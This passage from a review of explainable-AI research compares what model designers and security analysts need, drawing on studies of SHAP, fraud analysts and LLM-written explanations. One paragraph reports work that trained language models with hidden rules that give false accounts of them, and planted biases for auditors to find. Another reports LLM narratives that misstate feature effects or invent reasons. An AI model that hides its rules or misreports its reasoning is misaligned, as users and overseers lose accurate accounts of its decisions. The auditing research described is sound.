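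But a small tree is also a poor representative of interpretable models. A generalised additive model, or GAM, adds up a separate curve for each feature, and a designer can plot and inspect every curve. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, trained a GAM to predict income, and it was right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for boosted trees. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, predicted stroke patients' outcomes with two interpretable models and two that people cannot read directly. All four ranked patients about equally well. Medical and census data may suit additive models better than network traffic does. Nadeem and colleagues' software includes a GAM, but they report results only for the tree, which leaves out the most useful comparison, with a GAM on network traffic.

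The tree's one clear advantage was that the designer could see start time and source port in its splits without running SHAP.

### Data scientists who trust the chart

Kaur and colleagues watched 11 people with machine learning experience at a large technology company and found that people can see a defect without recognising it. Each participant received data from the 1994 US census, a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, and charts from either a GAM or SHAP. The researchers had altered the data to include problems that data scientists had described in earlier interviews. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless designer might do to fill in missing values. This produced a spike at age 38 in the model's predictions.

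Four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong with the ages, and only one noticed that the data contained three names for federal employees. On average, participants identified 2.5 of six issues, although Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant noticed the spike, a defect that the chart showed accurately, but explained it away: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

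Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real charts, but they were no less willing to deploy it. Overall, about two-thirds of participants rated the model as ready for deployment. People who used the GAM read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, which supports Nadeem and colleagues' preference for interpretable models. However, the GAM made no difference to willingness to deploy.

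None of the participants had built the model or would suffer if it failed. A designer who had filled in the missing ages would probably recognise the number 38, so the study may underestimate designers who work on their own models. It better represents a colleague who reviews a model before release. Habiba and colleagues' interviewees also used SHAP and LIME, so the tools are still current.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

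Nadeem and colleagues knew what was wrong with dates and source ports, so they recognised the problem in the SHAP values. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when a designer does not know what to look for. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added a marker (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class. They counted a model as spurious if adding the marker to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

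When Adebayo and colleagues gave a spurious model an image that contained the tag, feature attribution usually highlighted the tag. The blur was much harder to detect. Attribution also highlighted the tag in models that did not rely on it, which could lead a designer to repair a healthy model. When the images had no tag, the explanations gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. The explanations of spurious and normal models differed somewhat on such images, but a designer normally has no healthy copy of the model to compare against. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about whether some methods can reveal unknown shortcuts.

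Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for deployment. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), the median rating for a spurious model was 4 without an explanation. Each of the three kinds of explanation lowered it only to 3, the midpoint of the scale. Even when the researchers warned participants about possible spurious signals, only one method, TCAV, brought the median down to 2. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept that someone has named in advance, so it worked for people who already had a suspicion and a tool that could test it.

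More recent tests with people can make the task easier in the same way. In six sessions for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked the concepts that an image classifier should not use. They knew from the start that they were looking for spurious concepts.

False alarms have since become a more serious problem. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In a second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, and in a third, none did. The first classifier clearly learned the shortcut. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random dog above a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with dogs.

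All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three classifiers, including the one trained on images without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in an image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods gave to that area, while its usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3%. The attributions looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which does not use the classifier at all. The well-known discovery that a horse classifier relied on a photographer's watermark may therefore have been partly luck, since the explanation method would probably have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

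These results concern images, where a watermark has sharp edges, and a table of network flows has no close equivalent. But they show why Nadeem and colleagues were right to test the effect of shifting the start time, since SHAP had only given them reason to suspect that feature. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes such tests a general requirement for debugging, and argues that a claim about why a model fails should be one that an experiment could disprove.

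*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, begins with an inexpensive test of this kind. Suppose that a cue, such as a particular phrase, usually goes with label *k*. UNMASK looks at the training examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label, and calculates how often the model still predicts *k*:

$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat{y} = k \mid \text{cue present},\; y \neq k)$$

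It then compares this rate with the rate when the cue is absent, and runs more demanding tests with altered texts only on cues with a significantly higher rate. A designer could test the botnet detector the same way by checking whether it flags benign flows that use one of the suspicious source ports more often than other benign flows. The test needs such exceptions, and the training data contains none if the shortcut works perfectly there.

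### Automated debugging

A designer can also have a language model search for flaws. Liu and Yang made 24 flawed copies of eight models that predicted death or disability after a stroke. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of an established risk factor, and others had an implausible jump in predicted risk at a certain age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could send patients' data to a model and receive predictions, but could not see inside it. Liu and Yang asked it to list problems, without mentioning that they had planted any.

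GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It did far better than Adebayo and colleagues' participants, probably in part because it could experiment on the models instead of judging finished explanations. The task was also easier in some ways. Two of the three kinds of flaw changed the odds of a bad outcome by a factor of about 2.7, and general medical knowledge was enough to recognise a reversed risk factor, whereas recognising that a source port is spurious requires knowing how the data were collected.

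The long list of other problems was less useful. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% failed the check. Most of the failures were real but very small irregularities, but 15% of the 1,089 reports described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model. A designer would have to test every report before changing anything. Liu and Yang's own script found all 24 flaws, but they wrote it knowing which three kinds to look for. GPT-6 Astra also described each model with a formula that matched the model's predictions very closely. The typical formula had 128 terms, so few designers would learn much from reading it.

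Laboratories often study language models from the inside, but the value of explanation tools for these models varies with the defect. *Pando* (2026) trained language models to follow hidden decision rules and then tested whether tools that examine a model's internals helped predict its answers. When the model described its rule truthfully, asking it questions worked at least as well as any of the tools. When it gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based attribution did better. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three internal tools helped an automated auditor find a planted racial bias in medical models, but one of them made a planted age bias harder to find.

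Planted defects make these experiments possible because the researchers know the right answer, but they may also make the tools look better or worse than they are. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the defect into a model, and that tools that help with planted behaviour may not help with behaviour that arises naturally. The shortcuts in the botnet detector arose naturally, from the way the CTU-13 flows were recorded, and SHAP values alone could not have revealed that cause.

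## What users need in order to decide

An analyst who receives an alert from the botnet detector can dismiss it, investigate it or escalate it to a more senior colleague. The analyst can't retrain the model and usually can't search its training data. In the false alarm described earlier, the SHAP table shows only that a connection state of 54 and a source byte count of 186 raised the score, and the analyst must still decide what to do about a colleague's machine.

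The SHAP table leaves most of the analyst's questions open. What does state 54 mean? Does this machine often make such connections, and does its owner have a good reason to? Have other analysts seen similar alerts this month, and what did they turn out to be? If the attack is real, which other machines has it reached, and which address should the analyst block? The detector computes its score from twelve features of a single flow, and those features don't contain the answers, so the analyst has to look in logs and earlier cases or ask someone.

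A list of features can still show the analyst which part of a log to read first. It can also give a reason to distrust the score, if the top feature is plainly irrelevant. But the analyst has to know roughly how the tool produces the score to use the list this way. In *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020) watched six US Navy analysts use two tools on a simulated network of about 1,000 addresses while the researchers attacked it. One tool scored files for signs of malware, and the other flagged unusual traffic. The analysts had no clear idea how either tool produced its scores, and some distrusted or misused the tools as a result. One thought the malware scores seemed accurate, "but I would want more info on why it thinks it's malicious". The second tool's documentation explained its scores, but some analysts found the explanation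 hard to understand.

### What security practitioners asked for

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners for about an hour each and described four kinds of explanation to them: the features that mattered most, the model's confidence, similar examples, and relevant events from the history of the file or machine. Each kind initially appealed to between 14 and 16 of the practitioners, and only two thought that none would meet their needs.

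Such reactions are weak evidence, because most participants were judging a description and could imagine a version that suited their own work. Few of them would be reading explanations all day. Of the 18, two were security analysts, seven were managers, and the rest were engineers, developers, researchers and one penetration tester, who attacks systems to find their weaknesses. Mink and colleagues don't try to generalise from their counts.

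Ten participants would use explanations to judge whether the model was right, and nine would use them to understand the security event itself. Seven mentioned highlighted features as a way to judge the model and six mentioned confidence, but nobody mentioned confidence as a way to understand the event. A confidence of 90% can help an analyst decide which alert to open first, but it doesn't describe what the attacker did. Opinions differed even on using confidence to sort alerts. One manager wanted a rule that someone must investigate anything below 70%, while a researcher said that such figures make security people nervous, because "you don't want to be 72% confident".

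Another manager compared machine learning to a "check engine light", which shows a driver that something is wrong but not what the problem is or what to do about it. Mink and colleagues conclude that researchers have concentrated on explaining models and neglected explaining events. The two goals can overlap. An analyst learns something about both the model and the attack if the top feature is that a file contacted a server known to control malware, but learns very little about either from a connection state coded as 54.

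Participants also worried that explanations would take more time than they saved. One manager didn't know anyone who acts on an alert without investigating it first, so an explanation could be one more thing to read. A developer warned against overloading analysts with information. An engineer described a worse case, in which a wrong explanation leads an analyst to mistake a real attack for a false alarm.

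Mink and colleagues report that most participants thought poor accuracy, more than poor usability, keeps machine learning tools out of use. Their counts are less clear-cut. Ten participants named accuracy as a factor in choosing a tool and ten named usability, which includes being able to understand the tool's output, but 17 mentioned weaknesses in the accuracy of machine learning, compared with 13 who found it hard to use. One manager said that customers frustrated by a tool's false alarms "immediately throw it out". An explanation can help an analyst dismiss a false alarm faster, but the analyst still has to open the alert. Where one alert in ten thousand leads back to a real attack, a lower false alarm rate would probably save more time than any explanation.

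### Tests with crowd workers and fraud analysts

People can like an explanation and still decide no better with it. Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in them was more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, which was right 87% of the time by itself. Under these conditions, anything that persuades people to agree with the AI will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them think.

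Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants either judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers and had about 100 in each condition after screening. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words chosen with LIME. For the LSAT, it was a short written argument, based where possible on a test preparation book. Participants who judged reviews earned a bonus for exceeding 90%, so copying the AI would not have earned it.

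On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. No kind of explanation was significantly better than confidence alone on any task. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more willing to accept it but no better at judging whether it was right. Their accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

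The book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on the AI less. If so, the danger is greatest when users can't easily check the answer without the AI. An analyst facing an unfamiliar alert often can't, at least until the investigation is well under way.

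Part of the problem may be that an explanation gives only the reasons for the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues tried to correct this by also showing reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. Participants then agreed with the AI less often on doubtful cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

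Crowd workers spent about 17 seconds on a review and had no professional knowledge to apply. Experts might get more from an explanation, but few studies have tested this properly. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) discusses a study in which a model with SHAP explanations helped five anaesthetists predict dangerously low blood oxygen. The study compared this with the doctors' unaided judgement, so the benefit may have come entirely from the model's predictions.

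Amarasinghe and colleagues ran their own test at an online retailer, where the work resembles the handling of security alerts. A random forest gives each purchase a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves most purchases below 500 and declines those above 617, and analysts review the ones in between. In the test, three professional fraud analysts reviewed past purchases under seven conditions, with 500 purchases in each, and could approve, decline or escalate each purchase. In five of the conditions, they saw an explanation that listed six features. Three of these explanations came from SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, which is specific to decision trees. The other two were fakes, one made of random features and one of irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

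The researchers measured success in money, because a missed fraud costs the retailer more than a declined customer. They assumed that approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its value, including fees and the further fraud it attracts. Declining an honest customer costs 0.8 times the value of the purchase. Half of such customers give up the purchase (0.5), and one in ten leaves for good, taking future business worth three times as much (0.1 × 3 = 0.3). An approved honest purchase is worth four times its value, once for itself and three times for that future business. The share of possible revenue lost is then

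$$\text{loss} = \frac{3\,V_{\text{missed}} + 0.8\,V_{\text{declined}}}{4\,V_{\text{honest}}}$$

where *V*<sub>missed</sub> is the total value of the frauds that analysts approved, *V*<sub>declined</sub> that of the honest purchases they declined, and *V*<sub>honest</sub> that of all honest purchases. Escalated purchases counted as correct decisions but added ten minutes each to the time.

| What analysts saw | Loss | Average time | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
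|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% |

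The score alone made analysts 28 seconds faster. Adding real explanations slowed them by 6 to 16 seconds and did not reduce the loss, and fake explanations did about as well as real ones. Analysts had both the highest accuracy and the highest loss with LIME, which shows that accuracy can be misleading here. Only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than any in the table. If honest and fraudulent purchases had the same average value, that analyst would also lose about 13% of possible revenue, more than in any row.

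The explanations made the analysts more confident in their decisions. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME, but they didn't escalate fewer purchases. They also rated the fake explanations poorly, so they could tell something was wrong with them, yet their decisions hardly changed.

An earlier experiment with the same three analysts, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021), had more encouraging results. The analysts became faster but less accurate when they saw the score, and explanations restored much of the lost accuracy. But half of the purchases were fraudulent, the analysts couldn't escalate, and the researchers ignored the value of the purchases. Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment is closer to the real job, so it deserves more weight.

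The study was still small, with only about 75 frauds in each condition. Even the drop in fraud caught from 49% to around 39% was not statistically significant, and the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm. The analysts also went through the conditions in a fixed order, with the explanations last. Practice normally makes people faster, so it is unlikely to be the reason they were slower with explanations.

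In interviews afterwards, the analysts said explanations had helped them see where to look. They wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with their own and the company's past decisions. They also suggested using the explanation to rearrange the screen, bringing the relevant details of the purchase to the front so that analysts wouldn't have to scan everything.

### Explanations from security assistants

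Security companies sell assistants that use language models to explain alerts in ordinary sentences. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways for these assistants to justify their recommendations. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. They were right 65% of the time with a confidence display, 71% with a short written rationale, and 78% with a counterfactual, such as a statement that the alert would have had lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. They did best, at 82%, with a confidence bar that expanded to show a rationale, though this was not significantly better than the counterfactual. Counterfactuals took the most time and effort.

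A gain of 17 points over confidence alone is far more than Bansal and colleagues found for any explanation. But Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, doesn't report how often the assistant's recommendations were right. If they were nearly always right, the better explanations may only have persuaded more people to accept the recommendations, as in the experiments that Bansal and colleagues criticised. Each participant also saw only four alerts with each kind of explanation. One measure, which Rajhans calls "trust calibration", comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust the system, so it can't show whether they trust it at the right times. Some apparently didn't, since novices tended to over-trust the written rationales.

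A larger experiment outside security found the same problem with written explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, predict either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 320 people online, who each judged 20 cases. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

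None of the explanations made a significant difference to accuracy. People who read the neutral explanation followed the prediction significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. The extremely persuasive style didn't make people more compliant, but it slowed them down. A company therefore can't avoid over-reliance just by telling its assistant to write in a neutral tone.

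GPT-4o is no longer a leading model. Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to newer models and found the predictions and texts so similar that they did not expect different results from people. A more accurate assistant would give people fewer wrong predictions to follow, but it could also give them less practice at noticing errors.

Evidence from real security departments is scarcer. Ndichu and colleagues graded 87 studies of AI for handling alerts and found that only a small subset had evidence from operations. They classed a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot as production evidence from vendors or preprints, which they rank below peer-reviewed field tests with analysts.

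### Explanations rewritten for users

Some researchers have changed the content of the designer's explanation to suit users. The simplest change is to describe the features in the user's own terms. Zytek and colleagues (2021), in *Sibyl*, did this for child welfare screeners, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to follow up. With experts at a county human services department, they developed a tool that lists how much each "factor" in a case contributed to the model's prediction. Of the aids they tried, this list seemed the most promising. The test showed that the list suited its readers, but Zytek and colleagues left its effect on the screeners' decisions to future work.

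Renaming features doesn't necessarily make an explanation less faithful to the model, but combining them can. If a designer merges two features with SHAP values of +0.3 and −0.3 into one "family history" factor, the factor gets a value of zero, and the screener can't see that two strong influences cancelled out.

Designers also need to find out which features their users understand. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, used data from 1,440 participants to develop two questionnaires, one for numerical features and one for categorical features. In their example of a refused loan, an applicant will know what "income" means but may be puzzled by "character". A designer could use the scores to choose features before training, so the model would need no translation. However, the questionnaires measure how well people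 think they understand a feature. An analyst might correctly give the source port a high score, even though it was one of the two shortcuts in the botnet detector.

Plain-language narratives replace the whole table. Marusich and colleagues summarise work in which Martens and colleagues had a language model turn SHAP values into a short story about the prediction. General users found the story more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93% of cases, and they understood the model's reasoning much better. The story didn't affect whether they agreed with the model.

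A narrative can misstate the explanation it describes, though. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) checked what several language models wrote about SHAP values for unfavourable predictions, such as a high credit risk. Every model copied at least 90% of the feature values correctly, but the two small models correctly stated whether a feature had raised or lowered the risk only 71% to 76% of the time. More expensive models did better. Many of the errors on the credit data involved values that sound bad but had counted in the applicant's favour, such as having no checking account. When nothing in the data seemed to support the unfavourable prediction, the language models sometimes invented a reason.

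These errors are especially harmful because they make the explanation more plausible. A strange entry in a SHAP table may be the user's only clue that the model has learned something wrong. In the attack that the botnet detector missed, the remote desktop port had pushed the score towards "benign". A language model trained on text that describes this port as suspicious could easily write that the port had pushed the score towards "malicious", and the analyst would have no reason to look further.

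Even a faithful narrative can hide a problem. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested narratives about forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. They corrupted the inputs for some forecasts, giving winter weeks a history of very low consumption and summer weeks a history of very high consumption. The narratives described how the model had used these numbers but did not mention that they made no sense. Readers who saw only the SHAP values flagged 30% of the corrupted forecasts as unreliable, while those who also had a narrative flagged 15%. The narratives also made readers slightly more likely to correctly rate uncorrupted forecasts as reliable, so they may have been reassuring in general.

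The readers in this experiment were language models, so the results are only indirect evidence about people. Still, two of them resemble the results from the fraud analysts. The narratives didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the five tasks, and on one task a narrative about a different week raised the readers' confidence almost as much as the right one. Lukassen and colleagues suggest displaying a separate warning about unusual inputs before the narrative, so that fluent prose can't obscure it.

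Similar past cases are closer to what Mink and colleagues' participants wanted for understanding an event. If an alert resembles an attack from last month, the analyst can find out how that attack continued and what stopped it. The choice of cases matters a lot. A developer reported that examples from all over the world had confused people and that examples from their own environment were more practical. A manager wanted only cases from the last 90 to 120 days, because attackers change their methods. But the cases may resemble each other in ways that did not affect the model's score. And if an earlier analyst mistook an attack for harmless traffic, the next one may repeat the mistake.

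*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that learns from past investigations which kinds of information analysts consulted, such as packet counts or the content of the traffic, and suggests what to consult for a new alert. It then shows SHAP evidence for and against each type of attack, and the analyst decides. In a test with 13 people who were not security analysts, the assistant improved accuracy by 21.1% and cut the time taken by 24% when it made all its suggestions at once. Results were mixed when it made them step by step.

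This is one of the better results for a user-facing tool, and not recommending an answer may reduce over-reliance. But the benefit could have come from the choice of information as much as from the SHAP values. Singh and colleagues also had no records of real investigations, so they trained the assistant on simulated analysts. The assistant's SHAP values come from separate classifiers, each trained on one selection of features, so they may not match the reasons a company's own detector raised the alert.

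Suggested next steps would answer the analyst's most practical question, which is what to do about an alert. One of the managers whom Mink and colleagues interviewed wanted to know which addresses and ports to block so that an intruder couldn't move to another machine, but thought such advice riskier than a general explanation, since an analyst who follows a wrong instruction can make things worse. The right response to an attack depends on the company's network and priorities, which aren't among a flow detector's inputs, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model's computation can't justify blocking a port. Another manager doubted that suggestions were needed, because many departments already have playbooks, which set out approved responses to particular kinds of incident. In such a department, a link from the alert to the right page of the playbook might be more useful than a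 newly written recommendation.

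## Whether role or knowledge decides which explanation a person needs

Designers and analysts have different jobs, but they usually also know different things, so it is hard to tell which difference determines the explanation they need. If it is the job, a company can prepare one kind of explanation for the people who maintain its detector and another for the people who handle alerts. If it is knowledge, two analysts with the same job may need different explanations, and the company has to find out what each of them understands.

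### Sorting readers by role

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, sort people by their relation to the system:

- *Creators* build or own it.
- *Operators* give it inputs and receive its outputs.
- *Executors* make decisions informed by those outputs.
- *Decision-subjects* are the affected persons.
- *Data-subjects* are the people whose personal data went into the training.
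- *Examiners* audit or investigate the system.

One person can hold several of these roles. Someone who plans a drive with a phone app is operator, executor and decision-subject at once.

Most accounts of "the user" do not separate operators from executors. At a bank, the loan officer who meets the applicant may have no decision to make. They may only enter the details and pass on the result, because senior staff have already decided which results lead to a refusal. Tomsett and colleagues call the loan officer an operator and the senior staff executors. A first-tier security analyst who passes an alert to a senior colleague is also an operator, and mainly needs to be able to answer the colleague's questions about it. The roles are harder to assign in medicine, where Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the executor is the doctor, who recommends a treatment, or the patient, who accepts or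 refuses it.

They infer what people need from their roles, and distinguish explanations of outputs from transparency, which is information about the system's inner workings and training data. Creators need both to improve the system. Executors need explanations, but transparency will rarely help them unless they also operate the system. Data-subjects don't see any outputs, so only transparency can help them. Decision-subjects want explanations too, but a lender may worry that applicants will use them to game its model.

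Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, reduce such lists to two kinds of explanation. "Red" explanations (research, explore, debug) are for developers and researchers, who read them mostly during training. They should be faithful to the model and can be complex. "Blue" explanations (from letters in responsible, legal, trust and ethical) are for customers, patients and other lay users of a finished model, and should be simple. Biecek and Samek chose two categories because people can remember them, and accept that some cases will fit neither.

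They also object to reviewers who expect a user study for every new explanation method, since end users will never see a tool that developers use for debugging. They consider a method good if it measurably benefits the people it is for. This is a fair objection to testing a debugging tool on lay people, but the same standard is a reason to test the tool on developers, which researchers also seldom do.

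Security analysts don't fit the scheme well, because they are neither lay people nor developers. Neither do auditors. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) puts auditors and compliance officers on the red side with developers. Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Context*, reserve red for developers, researchers and designers, which leaves regulators on the blue side. An auditor examines the model closely, as a developer would, but often for legal reasons, which Biecek and Samek list under blue. Biecek and Samek also write that red readers are distinguished by their high level of technical knowledge. Their division therefore depends on both role and knowledge, and it gives no clear answer for someone in a red role who lacks that knowledge.

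### Sorting readers by knowledge or by goal

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that role names mix up what people know with what they need. A doctor and a patient can both be "consumers" of a diagnosis, but the doctor knows much more about medicine. An auditor may want as much detail as a developer without knowing as much about machine learning. Suresh and colleagues also reject a single scale from novice to expert. Such a scale would put doctors who have never used AI at the bottom, but many of them know from other medical devices that an output can be wrong.

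Their own framework classifies knowledge by how people acquire it and what it concerns. *Formal* knowledge comes from textbooks and courses, *instrumental* knowledge from using tools, and *personal* knowledge from experience, including the values people grow up with. Each kind can concern machine learning, the field the data come from, or the *milieu*, the physical and social surroundings in which people use the model.

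Needs are on a separate list, which has three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, to understand the model and to trust it. The middle level has seven objectives, including debugging the model, complying with regulations, deciding how to act on an output, and contesting a decision. The bottom level has five tasks, such as judging whether a prediction is reliable. A task can serve several objectives. For example, a doctor may want to know how reliable a prediction is before choosing a treatment, and a rejected applicant may want to know this to contest the rejection.

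Since Suresh and colleagues don't derive needs from knowledge, they can describe people whom other lists leave out. Members of the public, for example, may want to help debug a model because they can see that it is wrong about people like them. But their framework leads to less definite advice than a list of roles does. Suresh and colleagues write that a counterfactual might help someone detect discrimination, but that whether it is appropriate depends on the person's knowledge, objective and surroundings.

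Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, aim to classify people by their goals. They warn that professional titles can create "false dichotomies", because developers, theorists and data scientists may all want to understand the model better. Yet their four classes look much like roles. Developers debug the model, operators use its outputs to make decisions, validators check that it complies with rules, and subjects want to understand or contest decisions about themselves. The paper also gives each class typical job titles and a fixed level of knowledge. It rates patients' knowledge of the field as low, for instance, which is wrong for many people who have lived with an illness for years. Dhar and colleagues do acknowledge that one person can belong to several classes and that the classes are only meant as guidance.

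They also assign SHAP and LIME to developers and validators, and counterfactuals to operators, validators and subjects. The botnet detector is a counterexample, because the counterfactual that moved a flow back by four weeks was more useful to the designer than to the analyst.

### An analyst who joins the model team

Suppose that someone who has handled security alerts for ten years now helps maintain the botnet detector, but still covers an occasional night shift. In Suresh and colleagues' terms, this person's knowledge might look as follows:

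| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Almost none | Can run the team's training scripts | None yet |
| Network traffic | Protocols and common attacks | Log searches and packet viewers | Memories of past incidents |
| Milieu | Company rules and privacy law | Spam filters and other alerting products | Which departments do odd things at the end of the month |

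The former analyst's first job is to find out why the detector flagged the harmless flow, which had 186 source bytes and a connection state of 54.

If role decides, the former analyst is now a creator and should get the same explanations as the rest of the team, along with access to the model and its training data. Biecek and Samek's red category leads to similar advice, but they also assume that people in this category can understand complex technical explanations.

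If knowledge decides, the former analyst needs the same information in a different form. The tool could replace the code 54 with the name of the connection state, show the malicious training flows with the same values as log entries, and state in words which way each feature pushed the score. This could also help the team find errors, because someone who has read logs for ten years may recognise the source port as a shortcut sooner than a machine learning engineer who has never looked at network traffic.

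Classified by goal, the former analyst is a developer during the day and an operator on the night shift. When an alert arrives at three in the morning, they need help deciding whether to disconnect a machine, and a plot of the model's global behaviour would distract from that decision. Tomsett and colleagues would agree, since they define roles by what people do with the system. Nadeem and colleagues define designers and users the same way. Role and goal therefore lead to different advice mainly when a company treats "role" as a job title or a department.

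The disagreement with the knowledge-based view is more substantial, but the two views can be combined. A person's goal determines what information an explanation should contain, and their knowledge determines how to express it and what background to add. Experiments can test the claim about knowledge by giving people with different backgrounds the same explanation and task.

### Robots that explain themselves to two audiences

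In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) recruited 96 students from a university AI course and 83 crowd workers who knew nothing about programming or AI. The groups did not differ significantly in age or education. Participants imagined being space explorers trapped on another planet who needed robots to fetch their food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made the same moves, sometimes successfully and sometimes not, and differed only in their explanations.

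One robot gave reasons, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders. A second only announced its actions, for example "I will stand still." The third displayed five unlabeled numbers called Q-values, which estimate how much future reward each possible action will bring. The robot always takes the action with the highest value, but the values don't show why one action is better than another.

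Both groups preferred the robot that gave reasons, but they disagreed about the other two. Compared with students, crowd workers had about twice the odds of giving a higher ranking to the robot that announced its actions and about half the odds of giving one to the robot that displayed numbers.

The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, yet they considered the robot that displayed them more intelligent. Many believed the numbers would help them debug it, although only a small minority worked out that each number stood for an action. The crowd workers liked the announcements because they confirmed that the robot was doing what it said. Some also took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they could not understand them. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), a shorter account of the same study, warns that designers can unintentionally mislead people in this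 way, and that someone with worse intentions could manipulate the numbers.

Role can't explain the difference between the groups, because everyone had the same role in the story and nobody had to repair a robot. The students still approached the numbers as designers would. One wrote, "As an engineer, I want to fix things." Training in AI may therefore affect what people want from an explanation as well as what they can understand. If so, knowledge and needs are less independent than Suresh and colleagues' framework suggests.

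Ehsan and colleagues measured impressions, though, and did not test whether either group could predict what a robot would do next. The students' confidence that they could debug the robot was mostly unjustified. The students had not yet worked as designers, and they may differ from the crowd workers in ways other than their knowledge of AI.

### A formal model of the reader

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offer a mathematical account of how people interpret a saliency map, an explanation that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. They propose that people first expect the classifier to see what they see themselves. They then compare the map with the one they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and shift towards the answer whose map looks more similar. In symbols, a reader who sees image *x* and map *e*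 believes that the classifier chose class *c* with probability

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

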